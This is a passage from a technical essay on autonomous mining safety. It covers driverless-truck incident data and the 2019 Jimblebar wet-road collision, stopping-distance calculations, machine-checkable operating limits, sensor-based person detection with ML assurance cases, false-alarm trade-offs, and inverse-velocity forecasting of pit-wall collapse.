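The 91% fall also depends almost entirely on one year. The rate rose to 858 in 2015, fell to 724 and then 540, and dropped to 51 in 2018. Before that last drop, it had fallen by only 8% overall. Over the whole period, driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours and human-driven trucks 968, so switching to driverless trucks should lower the rate by about a tenth. A tenfold fall in a single year needs some other explanation, perhaps better software or a change in what people reported. It may also be an error in the figures. The published average for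 the whole period is 921, which is higher than the rate in any single year. That is impossible if all the figures come from the same incidents and hours.

The types of incident are more informative than the total. The averages imply about 585,000 hours of human driving and 499,000 driverless hours, which gives these rates:

| Type of incident | Human-driven: number (per million hours) | Driverless: number (per million hours) |
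|---|---|---|
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 (233) | 3 (6) |
| Contact with another machine | 135 (231) | 33 (66) |
| Failure to give way to another haul truck | 74 (127) | 0 |
| Any incident linked to a wet or slippery road (for human-driven trucks, also a rough one) | 32 (55) | 116 (233) |

Injuries fell by about 97%, because most had been to backs, necks and shoulders, and driverless trucks have no driver to be jolted. The permission system eliminated failures to give way. Contact with other machines fell by about 70%. However, incidents linked to road conditions were about four times as frequent with driverless trucks. Some of that increase may come from stricter recording of lane departures, but the study doesn't provide enough information to tell how much.

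Other things changed besides automation. The mine grew, the trucks gained software that predicted where other vehicles were heading, and staff learned from experience when the trucks needed a lower speed limit. Pascoe and colleagues had no comparison mine that kept human drivers, and they acknowledge that their labels involved interpretation and that people may not have reported every incident.

BHP also says that Jimblebar has 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without driverless trucks. Rio Tinto's figures, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce, show 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at autonomous sites and 2.76 at the others. Both comparisons come from the companies and are between different mines. Most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, so local roads and rules may account for part of the gap. Even so, the case that driverless trucks reduce collisions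 is fairly strong. The "more than 90%" that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote as an example of lower collision risk is weaker evidence, because most of the incidents it counts were not collisions.

### The night of 16 March 2019

The collision happened at about 11 p.m. on a Saturday, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar*. A fast-moving storm was crossing the mine. An unloaded driverless truck lost traction, left its lane and slid into the path of a loaded one. In ATN's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*, Andrew Chaplyn, director of mines safety at the state regulator, put the speeds at impact at about 14 km/h for the unloaded truck and 27 km/h for the loaded one. Nobody was hurt, but two people would have been in the crash if the trucks had had human drivers.

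The mine's procedure for this weather was to restrict the trucks' speed. BHP told the regulator that it had not applied the restrictions because the storm came so suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring the mine to have adequate controls in place while the investigation continued.

Neither BHP nor the regulator appears to have published a full investigation report, and the official summary that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote is four sentences long. The public accounts do not give the slope of the road, its friction, the amount of rain or the speed of either truck before the slide began. Nor do they say when the rain started or whether the unloaded truck was braking when it lost its grip. Without those facts, an outside engineer cannot work out whether a lower speed limit would have prevented the collision, or how early someone would have had to set it.

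### Stopping on a slippery ramp

An invented ramp can still show how quickly rain removes the margin for error. Suppose the ramp drops one metre for every ten metres of road, a grade of 10%. Gravity pulls the truck downhill with about a tenth of its weight. The tyres can hold it back with at most μ times its weight, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. The difference is available for slowing down, so the deceleration is roughly

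a = g(μ − s)

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and s is the grade, here 0.1. Putting this into the earlier stopping-distance formula, without the delay before the brakes bite, gives

d = v² / (2g(μ − s))

The truck's weight cancels out, although a loaded truck needs stronger brakes to use the available grip. At 27 km/h, or 7.5 metres per second, the results are:

| Friction coefficient | Deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance |
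|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.9 | 6 m |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 14 m |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 29 m |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 57 m |
| 0.1 | 0 | The truck does not stop |

Each second of delay adds 7.5 metres to the stopping distance. The distance also grows as friction falls, slowly at first and then very fast. Halving the friction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.3 adds about 8 metres, but reducing it from 0.2 to 0.15 adds 28. A controller who judges the road by how well the trucks have performed so far will get little warning before the stopping distance rises sharply.

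At a friction coefficient of 0.1, the brakes only balance the pull of the slope, so a sliding truck keeps its speed. With any less friction it speeds up, and a parked truck may start to slide. In these conditions the truck cannot reach a safe state on this ramp by braking to a stop, so the only protection is to keep it off the ramp beforehand.

An incident at a Western Australian mine suggests that the lower values in the table are plausible. In July 2017 an unloaded driverless truck lost traction at 47 km/h on a curved ramp with a slope of 7 degrees. It slowed to 9 km/h, left its programmed path, braked hard and came to rest four seconds later against a windrow, a bank of earth beside the road. If it was still doing 9 km/h when the hard braking began, its average deceleration was about 0.6 metres per second squared. On that slope this implies a friction coefficient of about 0.19. The true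 value may have been lower, since the windrow helped to stop the truck. An initial investigation found that the ramp was slippery because someone had put too much water on it, presumably to keep down dust.

A wet road can affect a truck's steering as well as its stopping distance, because tyres use the same grip to steer as to brake. The truck at Jimblebar left its lane. On a curve, a truck may slide sideways at a speed from which it could have stopped on a straight road.

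### Working as designed and still unsafe

Engineers who analysed the data from the 2017 slide concluded that the truck had "operated as designed". Mining Magazine likewise reported that road conditions, not a fault in the control system, appeared to have caused the Jimblebar collision. Even if both accounts are right, a truck that works as designed can still endanger someone driving a pickup on the same ramp, and replacing parts that worked as intended will not prevent another slide.

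Carmakers address this problem with ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which traces such hazards to "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can lie in the specification, when designers left out a situation that the vehicle will meet, or in performance, when a sensor or program cannot do the job well enough in that situation. BSI's *Driving safety forward* adds that the standard covers hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The standard gives guidance on design and testing, and ISO has listed it for revision since October 2025. It applies to road vehicles, so no mine has to follow it, but the distinction between specification and performance is easy to apply to mining.

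Both kinds of insufficiency apply to the trucks at Jimblebar. Pascoe and colleagues write that driverless trucks cannot "see" wet roads and depend on traction control and on people who set speed zones. Traction control has a performance limit because it responds only once the wheels slip. The specification was insufficient because it left earlier warnings to people, and nobody gave one in time on the night of the storm.

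Some of the trucks' safety responses made the problem worse. When a truck lost its network connection it stopped at once, and on a wet road it often slid out of its lane. Trucks also slid after braking for objects that the sensors suddenly detected, and the sensors could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle. Early on, a truck that reached a 20 km/h zone at 60 km/h braked immediately. On the invented ramp with a friction coefficient of 0.2, slowing from 60 to 20 km/h takes about 126 metres, so a speed zone that starts at the wet patch starts far too late.

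Wet roads were already the best documented hazard for these trucks by the time of the March 2019 collision, even if the storm was unusual. By the middle of 2018, the mine had recorded 116 driverless-truck incidents linked to wet and slippery roads, more than for any other hazard. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found ten losses of traction among 53 summaries of driverless-truck incidents that the state regulator released for 2010 to 2021. In one of them, in May 2018, a truck slid from a wet surface onto a dry one, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side. In February 2020, after rain, a driverless truck ran into the back of another on a pit ramp in the same state.

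Haight and Burgess-Limerick say nobody knows whether human drivers would slide less often, but they think an alert, experienced driver would probably notice the state of the road and slow down. Pascoe and colleagues add that drivers warned each other about slippery stretches. Automation removed these warnings, and whatever replaces them has to supply the same information.

The Christmas Creek collision a month earlier raises a similar question, although it was not raining. Fortescue denied any failure of its autonomous system, but software that allowed the truck to move off again would be unsafe even if it worked as designed.

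### Operating conditions that a machine can check

The first part of a remedy is to state the operating conditions in terms that someone can measure. "Not in heavy rain" is too vague, because two people can disagree about when it starts to apply. It would also have missed the 2017 slide, which happened on a road that the mine itself had watered. The useful quantity is the grip that a truck needs on a particular stretch of road. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula, with t for the delay before braking and D for the distance available, gives

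μ(min) = s + v² / (2g(D − vt))

On the invented ramp, a truck travelling at 27 km/h needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.23 to stop within 30 metres after a one-second delay. At 14 km/h it needs only about 0.13. The mine would have to add a margin for steering and uneven wetness, but the manufacturer can test a truck against such a figure, and an inspector can check it.

Besides grip, a full statement would give the steepest slope and tightest curve allowed at each speed, loaded and unloaded, and the weakest network signal at which the truck may keep moving. It would also specify which crewed vehicles may be nearby and the light and dust conditions in which the sensors still work. Combinations of conditions need limits too, because a speed that is safe on a wet level road may be unsafe on a wet ramp.

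An accurate map is a less obvious condition for running driverless trucks. Pascoe and colleagues describe trucks that reversed over banks of earth missing from the mine's digital model. The sensors detected the banks at first, but someone overrode the warning and the trucks carried on. A mine should therefore require a recent survey before running the trucks, just as it would require a dry road.

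The mine also needs a way to detect when the conditions end. A rain gauge on the ramp gives early warning but does not measure grip. Wheel slip on a passing truck is a more direct sign of poor grip, but it appears only once the truck has begun to lose control. A better arrangement would combine rain gauges and the water carts' records with gentle test braking on a level stretch before the ramp. The measurement should also fail safely, so that if the gauge stops reporting, the trucks behave as though it were raining hard.

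The system then has to respond automatically. Trucks already on the ramp should slow gradually and continue to level ground rather than make an emergency stop, while trucks elsewhere stay off it. The traffic system could also let only one truck use the ramp at a time, in either direction. At Jimblebar, the unloaded truck would still have left its lane, but the loaded truck would not have been on the ramp, so they would not have collided. In the hierarchy of controls, this separation ranks above a speed limit that somebody has to remember to set. Because the surface can stay slippery for some time after the rain ends, the mine should measure the grip again before it restores normal speeds.

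The main objection is false alarms. A gauge that halts the fleet for every shower will annoy the people who run the mine, and they may raise its threshold or disconnect it. Responding in stages makes this less likely, since a brief shower would slow the trucks instead of stopping production. The mine should also record every change to the threshold, so that an inspector can see whether it has gradually risen.

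### Leaving the decision to a controller

Western Australia's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining gave little guidance on rain. According to Mining Technology, it contained only a general statement about suspending operations "during adverse weather". Someone has to decide what counts as adverse, and that person may be far from the road. ATN reports that controllers direct the trucks from rooms at the mines and in Perth, and that the regulator considers it critical that somebody verifies local conditions.

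The main weakness is the delay while someone notices the rain and tells the control room, and a controller decides what to do and sets the speed zones. If those steps take two minutes, a truck travelling at 27 km/h covers another 900 metres at the old speed. The people involved also have other work. Mineworkers told Pascoe (2023) that their new tasks included updating the digital mine, clearing objects that trucks had detected and calling trucks in to load. Suspending haulage also costs money, which gives a controller a reason to wait.

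Suppose that a mine has ten sudden storms a year and that controllers restrict the trucks in time for nine of them. The fleet would then be running at full speed in one storm a year. An automatic trigger that misses one storm in a hundred would reduce this to one storm in ten years. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that miss rate from natural storms alone would take 300 storms without a miss, or 30 years, so the mine would have to test the trigger with water carts on a closed ramp.

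Unlike a rain gauge, a controller can read a forecast and clear the ramps before it rains, or act on a hazard that nobody listed in advance. It therefore makes sense to let controllers restrict the trucks earlier than the automatic system would. They should not be able to lift an automatic restriction without a fresh measurement, and the trucks' safety should not depend on a controller acting first.

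### Whether strict requirements cost lives

If driverless trucks are already safer than human drivers, any requirement that delays them may leave people exposed to the greater danger. BHP has relied on the first part of this argument, speeding up the automation of its heavy vehicles because of the 75% difference in collisions, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*. A regulator who ignores the argument will consider the people a flawed system might kill but overlook the drivers it would have taken out of the cab.

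Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul-truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012, or about one every two and a half years. If each killed one person, and if automation prevented deaths in the same proportion as BHP's collisions, delaying automation across the state by a year would lead to roughly 0.3 more deaths. Fleets have grown since 2012, so the present figure could be higher. Either way, such a delay would be hard to justify for a requirement that produced only paperwork.

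But the argument treats automation as all-or-nothing. The benefits at Jimblebar came from empty cabs and controlled traffic, and a rule about wet roads would remove neither. The risks may also fall on different people than the benefits do. Truck drivers gain most from automation, while people in pickups and graders could be hit by a sliding truck. A fatal accident could also delay automation, and Pascoe and colleagues warn that the industry might abandon driverless vehicles altogether if it does not understand them well enough.

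The argument is strongest against requirements that take years to satisfy, such as proving a very low failure rate from operating hours alone, and weak against those a mine can meet provisionally in a few weeks, such as connecting a rain gauge to a cautious speed limit. At first, the limit would stop or slow the trucks more often than necessary. If a truck that works 6,000 hours a year lost 100 hours of haulage, the loss would be under 2%, and the mine could recover part of it by measuring grip directly and relaxing the limit where the measurements allowed.

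## Cameras that detect people in dust and darkness

The system has to infer from images, echoes or radio signals whether a person is standing in a truck's path, because no instrument can show this the way a rain gauge can show that a ramp is wet.

The New South Wales Resources Regulator's guideline *Autonomous mobile plant* defines proximity detection as technology that scans for people or vehicles and warns of them without acting automatically. Collision avoidance also slows or stops the machine. Americans use "proximity detection" more loosely. According to *Alternate Technologies Applicable To Proximity Detection on Mobile Machines*, the approved "proximity detection" systems for underground coal mines take control of the machine to prevent contact.

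Both are back-up protection for when people and machines have already come too close. NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision of equipment in autonomous function* (2025) lists them among the critical controls for autonomous equipment, along with mine layout and the separation of people from vehicles. According to Mining Monthly's *Combination proximity detection devices seen safer*, the regulator has investigated incidents in which well-established controls failed and such a system might have been a "last chance" barrier. Many mines had only simple versions a few years ago. NSW Resources Regulator's *Proximity awareness and collision avoidance* (2022) found equipment at open-cut coal mines ranging from mirrors and reversing alarms to satellite positioning with virtual exclusion zones.

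### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose the fitter is crouching beside the broken-down pickup as a driverless truck approaches through dust. The truck's camera takes, say, ten pictures (frames) a second. A neural network draws a rectangle around anything it classifies as a person and gives each rectangle a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards any that score below a threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed people but more false alarms.

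A tracker then links the rectangles around the same person in successive frames and estimates where that person is heading. This requires the person's distance as well as their image. *The Future of Mine Safety*, a review of camera-based systems, describes a design for underground loaders that pairs a thermal camera with a distance sensor to estimate the speeds of both the loader and the pedestrian. If their paths are likely to meet, the system sounds an alarm, slows the machine or brakes.

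*Machine situational awareness* (Bissonette, 2023) presents a fuller research design from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The design combines radar, lidar, stereo cameras and thermal imaging. It projects the machine's path, compares the likely outcomes of several interventions and can override the machine's controller.

The system can miss the fitter at any step. The network may classify him as part of the pickup, or the tracker may attach his rectangle to the wrong object. Each step also takes time. If the tracker needs ten frames to confirm a detection, a truck travelling at 40 km/h covers another 11 metres. In the earlier example, this raises the stopping distance from about 32 metres to 43 on a dry road, and from 52 to 63 on a wet one.

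### What each sensor misses

| Sensor | Person behind a wall | Person in thick dust | Person crouching or partly hidden | Person without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Misses | Often misses | May miss, especially if the training images lack that posture | Can detect |
| Thermal camera | Misses | Less affected by thin dust or smoke, but not immune | May miss, for the same reason | Can detect |
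| Lidar | Misses | Dust can hide the person or look like an object | Few laser pulses may reach the person | Can detect |
| Radar | Misses | Usually still detects | The echo may be weak or merge with a nearby machine's | Can detect |
| Magnetic-field tag | Can often detect through rock or coal | Detects | Detects | Misses |

Dust, weak light, strong local reflections and clutter blur a person's outline in camera images, according to *YOLO-SCC*, a paper on detecting miners underground. Thermal cameras do not need light, but a person stands out less against warm rock or a hot engine. For lidar, *Mine-DW-Fusion* describes a method that removes points whose echoes look like dust or fog before it groups the rest into objects. As with Caterpillar's trucks, the software must not filter out a person as dust.

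Tags are the only sensors in the table that can work around a blind corner, which makes them valuable underground. But other equipment can interfere with their signals, and *Alternate Technologies Applicable To Proximity Detection on Mobile Machines* also lists short range and poor accuracy as disadvantages. According to *Survey of Collision Avoidance Systems for Underground Mines*, one product has the tag built into the miner's cap lamp, which few people would go underground without.

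The same survey lists a commercial system that combines radio, radar and a magnetic field. But all three could miss a visitor without a tag who crouches behind a parked pickup, so mines that add sensors still need gates and closed roads. The survey also lists a tracking radar for open-pit mines with a range of up to 30 metres, slightly less than the truck in the example needs to stop on a dry road.

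### Two tests on pictures from mines

A detector trained on public roads is a poor starting point for a mine. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a study of open-source driving software on work sites, describes a standard lidar model that recognises only cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. Work sites also have rocks, earth banks, heavy machines and workers in high-visibility clothing. Most public off-road datasets were recorded from small vehicles, whose sensors have a very different view from sensors on a large machine.

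Two recent studies trained detectors on pictures from underground mines:

| | Colour images (2026) | Thermal images (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 31,396 images from underground coal mines | 7,049 images from a university's experimental mine |
| Conditions | Drilling work, with uneven light, blur and partly hidden miners | Work, rest and staged emergencies, with heat sources and artificial fog |
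| Share of people found | 85.3–87.9% | 68.9–73.2% |
| Share of detections that were correct | 83.7–86.6% | 75.7–80.5% |
| Left untested | Scenes without people, other kinds of mine, computers on vehicles | A separate set of test images, real emergencies, use on a mining vehicle |

The colour-image study is the stronger of the two. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary and Fine-Tuned Object Detectors for Underground Mine Personnel Detection*, Essien and Frimpong (2026) compared four detectors trained on mine images with four general models that look for whatever a user names, such as "coal miner". They kept images from the same sequence together when splitting the data, so that near-copies of the test images did not appear in the training set. The best general model found only half of the miners. The general models date from 2022 to 2024, so newer ones may do better.

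The detector with the best overall score, YOLO26s, found 86.6% of the 3,408 miners in the test images. It missed about 456 people and made about as many false detections, roughly one for every seven images. Some of these errors would not matter on a truck, because the scoring rule counts a rectangle around a real miner as both a miss and a false detection if it doesn't closely overlap the correct one.

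Surprisingly, YOLO26s found 94% of miners in dark images but only 80% in bright ones, and it did better on blurred images than on sharp ones. Glare from lamps may explain part of this. Essien and Frimpong warn that the conditions overlap, and they do not attribute the differences to any one condition. The model found 86% of miners who looked small in the image, a lower rate than for other miners. This is a concern for haulage because a truck has to detect people while they are still far away.

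The breakdown is also inconsistent with the overall score. YOLO26s scored 92.9% on blurred images and 87.8% on the rest, but its overall score is lower than both. That cannot happen if all three figures come from the same images at the same confidence threshold. The breakdown may come from a lower threshold, at which the detector would also have made more false detections than the overall figures show.

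More importantly, Essien and Frimpong removed every image without a miner, so their results cannot show how often the detector would stop a truck on an empty road, where trucks spend nearly all their time. They also measured speed on a data-centre processor, and their images show drilling work rather than the view from a moving truck.

*A Comprehensive Dataset for Underground Miner Detection in Diverse Scenario* (Addy, Gurumadaiah et al., 2025) describes thermal images of people standing, sitting, squatting, bending and lying down, recorded from a four-legged robot for use in search and rescue. The detection model performed worst on bending people, often labelling them as standing. It also sometimes mistook bending or sitting people for background, which could be fatal because the person goes undetected. Labelling the wrong posture is less serious, though it probably lowers the reported hit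 rate. Standing people made up 44% of the labels, which may partly explain why the model did worse on bending people.

Addy and colleagues report results on the same images they used to monitor training, so performance on new images could be worse. They took the images from video but do not describe keeping neighbouring frames together when they divided the data. If near-identical frames ended up in both the training and evaluation sets, the results are too favourable.

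Some published detectors score higher. Essien and Frimpong cite a thermal detector with an average precision of 96.25%. Average precision summarises performance across all confidence thresholds, but a detector on a truck has to run at a single threshold.

### From single frames to whole encounters

All of these scores count single images, but the fitter needs the truck to detect him at least once, early enough to stop. Suppose that the detector misses a person in 5% of frames and that the truck has ten frames in which to act. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing the person in all ten is

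0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

That would be far better than any safety integrity level requires. But the ten frames cover only one second, and they show the same person in the same jacket through the same dust. If one cause blinds every frame or none, the chance is 1 in 20. The average miss rate per frame is 5% in both cases:

| How the misses arise | Chance of missing the person in all ten frames |
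|---|---|
| Each frame fails independently | 1 in 10 trillion |
| In 1% of encounters one cause blinds every frame, and all other misses are independent | 1 in 100 |
| One cause blinds either every frame or none | 1 in 20 |

In the middle case, four-fifths of the missed frames are harmless because the system detects the person in the next frame. The other fifth cause nearly all the danger. A developer could halve the average miss rate without making the truck any safer by removing only harmless misses.

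A tracker that stops the truck after a single detection is most likely to catch the fitter, but it will also stop for false detections. If 1% of frames on an empty road contain an independent false detection, about 10% of ten-frame windows will contain at least one. At ten frames a second, that is more than 300 needless stops an hour. Requiring a detection in six of the ten frames would nearly eliminate these stops, but even with independent errors, the chance of overlooking a person would rise from 1 in 10 trillion to about 1 in 16,000.

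A useful test therefore counts encounters rather than video frames. In each encounter, the tester stages an approach, notes the last point at which the truck could still stop, and records a miss if the system has not commanded braking by then. The n in the 3/n rule is then the number of varied encounters. Neither of the two mine studies includes such a test, so their detection rates cannot be converted into the chance that a truck will hit someone.

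### An assurance case for the detector

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a University of York method for building one, which they call a "safety case", for a machine-learning component. The method has six stages, and developers return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a gap.

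The first step is scoping, in which engineers decide what part of the truck's safety depends on the detector. In the example, the truck must stop for people and needs 63 metres to do so on the wet road. The detector might then be required to "report any person on or near the truck's path while the truck is at least 65 metres away." The requirement on the camera can be less strict if a radar shares the task and the two do not fail together. If the mine expects a controller to catch the detector's mistakes, the case must also cover that person's limits, including the tendency to trust automated output too readily.

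In the second stage, developers turn this share into testable figures. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of identifying any person in a defined area, whatever their pose, with an accuracy of at least 0.93. On its own, that figure has the same weakness as any average over frames. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) argues that a requirement should also state the distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many errors in a row the system can tolerate. For the truck, developers might allow no more than three missed frames in a row once a person is within 65 metres.

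The third stage deals with data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant images are taken from the height of a haul truck's camera. Accurate labels follow a fixed rule for marking a person whose legs are hidden behind a wheel. Balanced data include enough people bending and crouching, even if most workers stand.

Completeness is the hardest of the four because each condition multiplies the number of cases to cover. Five postures, four levels of light, four levels of dust, five distances and four degrees of concealment make 1,600 combinations. Collecting 300 varied examples of each would take 480,000 images. Hawkins and colleagues accept that full coverage is rarely possible but require developers to identify the gaps and explain why each is acceptable. A mine can also restrict operation in conditions the images don't cover. If there are no images of half-hidden people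 in thick dust at 60 metres, the trucks should drive more slowly in thick dust until somebody collects those images.

Rare combinations of conditions are especially likely to be missing from training data, since developers usually collect data that represent normal work. AMLAS therefore calls for a separate verification set that concentrates on difficult but realistic scenes. The developers must not see this set, because they could otherwise train the model to pass those examples without fixing the wider weakness.

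During the fourth stage, model learning, developers train several candidates, test them and record why they chose one. In Essien and Frimpong's benchmark, for example, YOLOv8s found about 44 more miners than YOLO26s but made about 112 more false detections. Because neither is clearly better, an inspector should be able to read why the supplier chose one.

Verification, the fifth stage, must be independent of development and report results for each condition. Suppose a detector misses people in 2% of clear encounters and 30% of dusty ones. If one test encounter in ten is dusty, the average miss rate is 4.8%. At a mine where half the encounters are dusty, the same detector misses 16%. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, address this by weighting test results according to how people will use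 the system. That is better than a plain average, but Burton points out that nobody knows the exact mix of conditions. A mine should therefore also set a minimum detection rate for dusty encounters alone.

Some methods can support the tests by proving mathematically that small changes to the pixels of one image will not alter the network's result. Hawkins and colleagues caution that such a proof gives little information about how the network will perform in rain, and the same must apply to dust.

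In the final stage, engineers install the detector in the truck and test the whole chain. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that tracking can bridge a few missed frames, because people do not disappear from one frame to the next. This helps only if the system has already detected the person. They also describe a detector that is right in 80% of frames and takes a majority vote across them. With 11 frames and independent errors, the vote would be wrong about 1% of the time, but if one cause made all the frames fail together, it would still be wrong 20% of the time. A mine could first run the detector on crewed trucks without connecting it to the brakes, and compare its output with what the drivers report.

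AMLAS does not set a pass mark, and it takes the truck-level safety requirements as given. A supplier can therefore complete all six stages with weak evidence, or build a careful case on a hazard list that omits crouching people. The method focuses on models trained with labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for controllers that learn by trial and error, such as the experimental ones for loading ore. AMLAS is useful to an inspector mainly because the supplier must set out the evidence for each claim about the detector, so the inspector can see which claims have none.

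### Scenes unlike the training data

Even a careful data plan will miss some scenes. AMLAS therefore requires the system to check during operation that its assumptions still hold. The simplest checks compare a measured quantity with a limit. If developers trained the detector in daylight, a light meter can signal when it becomes too dark. Image contrast and the number of lidar points can signal when there is too much dust. Engineers can test these limits as they would test a simple instrument such as a rain gauge.

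A broader check compares each picture with the training data. A common method takes the list of intermediate numbers that the network computes from a picture and flags the picture if this list is too far from those of the training pictures. This may catch a condition that nobody thought of, such as snow at a mine where it rarely falls. But it can also miss a small, important difference. If a fitter is in an unusual posture on a familiar haul road, the numbers may be almost the same as for the empty road.

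The detector's own confidence score is a weaker guide. Burton explains that a score of 0.8 should mean the detection is correct about 80% of the time. Developers can test this for the objects the network detects, but it draws no rectangle around a person it misses, so there is no score to test.

The truck's response to a warning is as important as the check itself. Burton lists suppressing a model's output as a common response to unfamiliar inputs. This could be dangerous for a person detector, because discarding the output "person" would let the truck carry on. It is safer to keep any detection, and to slow the truck even if nothing is detected, because a lack of detections in an unfamiliar scene is weak evidence that the road is clear.

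Developers can test the check by leaving a whole condition, such as snow or welding glare, out of the training data and then testing the system on it. They should report how often the detector misses a person and the check raises no flag, because a high overall rate of flagged scenes could hide a poor result on this measure.

### When false alarms make people less safe

False alarms endanger people as well as slowing production. At Jimblebar, trucks that braked for suddenly detected objects sometimes slid on wet roads. False alarms can also annoy operators into switching the system off. If a detector catches 99% of people when it is on but is switched off a tenth of the time, it protects people in about 89% of encounters, fewer than a detector that catches 95% and stays on.

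Trucks encounter people so rarely that even with a modest false alarm rate, false alarms will outnumber real encounters. At the hypothetical mine described earlier, each truck met a person about once in ten years. If each truck also stopped needlessly once a week, only about one stop in 520 would be for a person. Anyone clearing those stops would soon expect the road to be empty.

On a driverless truck, that person may be a controller looking at a screen. The Jimblebar trucks reversed over unmapped earth banks after someone had overridden a correct detection. Software that lets a controller clear a stop with one click makes it easier to repeat that mistake when the truck has detected a person. Before clearing a stop, the controller should need a current view of the area in front of the truck or confirmation from someone on site.

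Evidence from mines suggests that the problem is real but doesn't show how large it is. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Vehicle interaction controls in NSW mines* (2023) concluded that no mine in the state had yet installed a system that could reliably distinguish hazards from spurious conditions, although the technology had existed for decades. In the United States, *Mobile PDS User Feedback* (Bellanca) describes interviews with 223 people at seven mines about whether proximity detection on mobile machines hindered their work and whether they trusted it. Only one mine had fitted it to all its haulage machines, and use had fallen since 2015. That year, the federal mine safety agency estimated that the systems could prevent 15 deaths and 70 injuries over ten years. Needless stops may have contributed to the decline, but cost or unreliable hardware could also explain it.

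Raising the confidence threshold is the easiest way to reduce false alarms, but also the most dangerous, because it increases missed detections. Limiting how the machine responds to a detection is safer. NIOSH's *Proximity Detection* describes a prototype for underground machines that blocks only the movements that would endanger a nearby worker. A haul truck has fewer options, but it can slow down on a doubtful detection and stop if the next frames or a second sensor confirm it. It has to slow down enough to stop in time if the person is real.

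A requirement for person detection should limit needless stops as well as missed people, and suppliers should measure both at the same threshold and under the same conditions. Measuring needless stops takes many hours of driving on empty roads in dust, rain and darkness. Once the system is in use, the mine should log every override, every threshold change and every hour the detector is switched off. The reliability calculation should count the hours when the detector is off as time when the truck could not stop for a person.

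## Forecasts of ground failure that an inspector can check

Testers cannot stage the collapse of a pit wall the way they can put a dummy in front of a truck 300 times. The person who decides whether a crew may work below a slope therefore has to judge a forecast largely by the reasoning behind it. Geotechnical engineers, who study how ground moves and fails, usually have time to examine that reasoning, often hours or days, whereas a fitter near a moving truck has seconds to predict what it will do next.

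The engineer needs to know which part of the slope is moving, when it may fall and how far the rock may travel. The forecast also needs to include a margin of error and the measurements behind it, so that a second person can repeat the calculation. From a risk score of 0.83 alone, the engineer cannot decide whether to clear one bench (a step in the pit wall) or the whole pit, or whether to do it now or at the end of the shift.

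### Extending a line to zero

Mines already forecast slope collapse with the inverse-velocity method, which anyone can check with a ruler. Radar measures how fast the slope is moving. The slope speeds up as it approaches collapse, and 1 divided by its velocity, plotted against time, often falls roughly in a straight line. Engineers extend the line to zero and take the time where it reaches zero as the forecast.

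Suppose a wall moves 10 mm a day now and 20 mm a day after five days. Its inverse velocity has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05 days per millimetre. Another five days at the same rate takes it to zero, so the forecast is day ten. For velocities v₁ and v₂ at times t₁ and t₂, the failure time is

t(f) = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) × v₁ / (v₂ − v₁)

If the wall was really moving at 18 mm a day on day five, the forecast moves to just after day eleven, and at 22 mm a day, to just after day nine. An inspector can redo this arithmetic in a minute and see how much the forecast depends on one reading.

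The straight line is an assumption. *Towards Landslide Predictions* gives the law behind it, in which acceleration is proportional to some power of velocity:

dv/dt = A·v^α

If α is 2, a wall that doubles its speed quadruples its acceleration, and a plot of 1/v (the inverse of its speed) against time falls in a straight line. For any other value of α, the line curves. According to the paper, researchers fitted this law to several landslides only after the event, when they already knew the time of failure. Forecasts made before a failure are better evidence. Rose and Hungr report three in *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines*, made between two weeks and three months ahead, for failures of 1 to 18 million cubic metres.

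*Analysis of failures in open pit mines and consideration of the uncertainty* (Cabrejo-Liévano, 2013) provides the largest set of forecast errors, covering 74 pit-wall collapses. For each collapse, Cabrejo-Liévano, an engineer at the radar maker GroundProbe, took the data available at the last point that still left time for an orderly evacuation and extended the line to forecast when the wall would collapse. The forecasts were more often late than early, which is dangerous because the wall collapses before the predicted time.

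One reason is that inverse velocity would reach zero only at infinite speed, so every wall must fall before the line reaches zero. In half of the collapses of steep rock walls, velocity averaged over 24 hours never exceeded about 133 mm a day. The wall in the example would reach that speed 18 hours before day ten. A few walls fell at a 24-hour average of about 6 mm a day, which is slower than the first reading in the example.

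The averaging period also affects the forecast. A one-hour average is noisy but up to date, whereas a 24-hour average shows a trend earlier but lags behind a wall that is speeding up. Cabrejo-Liévano recommends clearing the area below a steep rock wall 8.5 hours before the forecast time with one-hour averages, and more than 21 hours before it with 24-hour averages. Even then, about one collapse in 20 would come before the evacuation. An inspector can compare these margins with the mine's own procedure. However, all 74 walls in the study collapsed, so it cannot show how often the method predicts a collapse that never happens. Cabrejo-Liévano also warns that the method doesn't work for brittle failures, in which rock breaks with little measurable acceleration.

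Comparing successive forecasts gives a further check. *Towards prospective failure time forecasting of slope failures* (Leinauer, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes a change from unstable forecasts that diverge to reliable ones that converge. If Monday's data predict failure on the 20th, Tuesday's on the 12th and Wednesday's on the 27th, nobody should plan a shift around any of those dates. The engineer should therefore have the whole series of forecasts, not only the latest.

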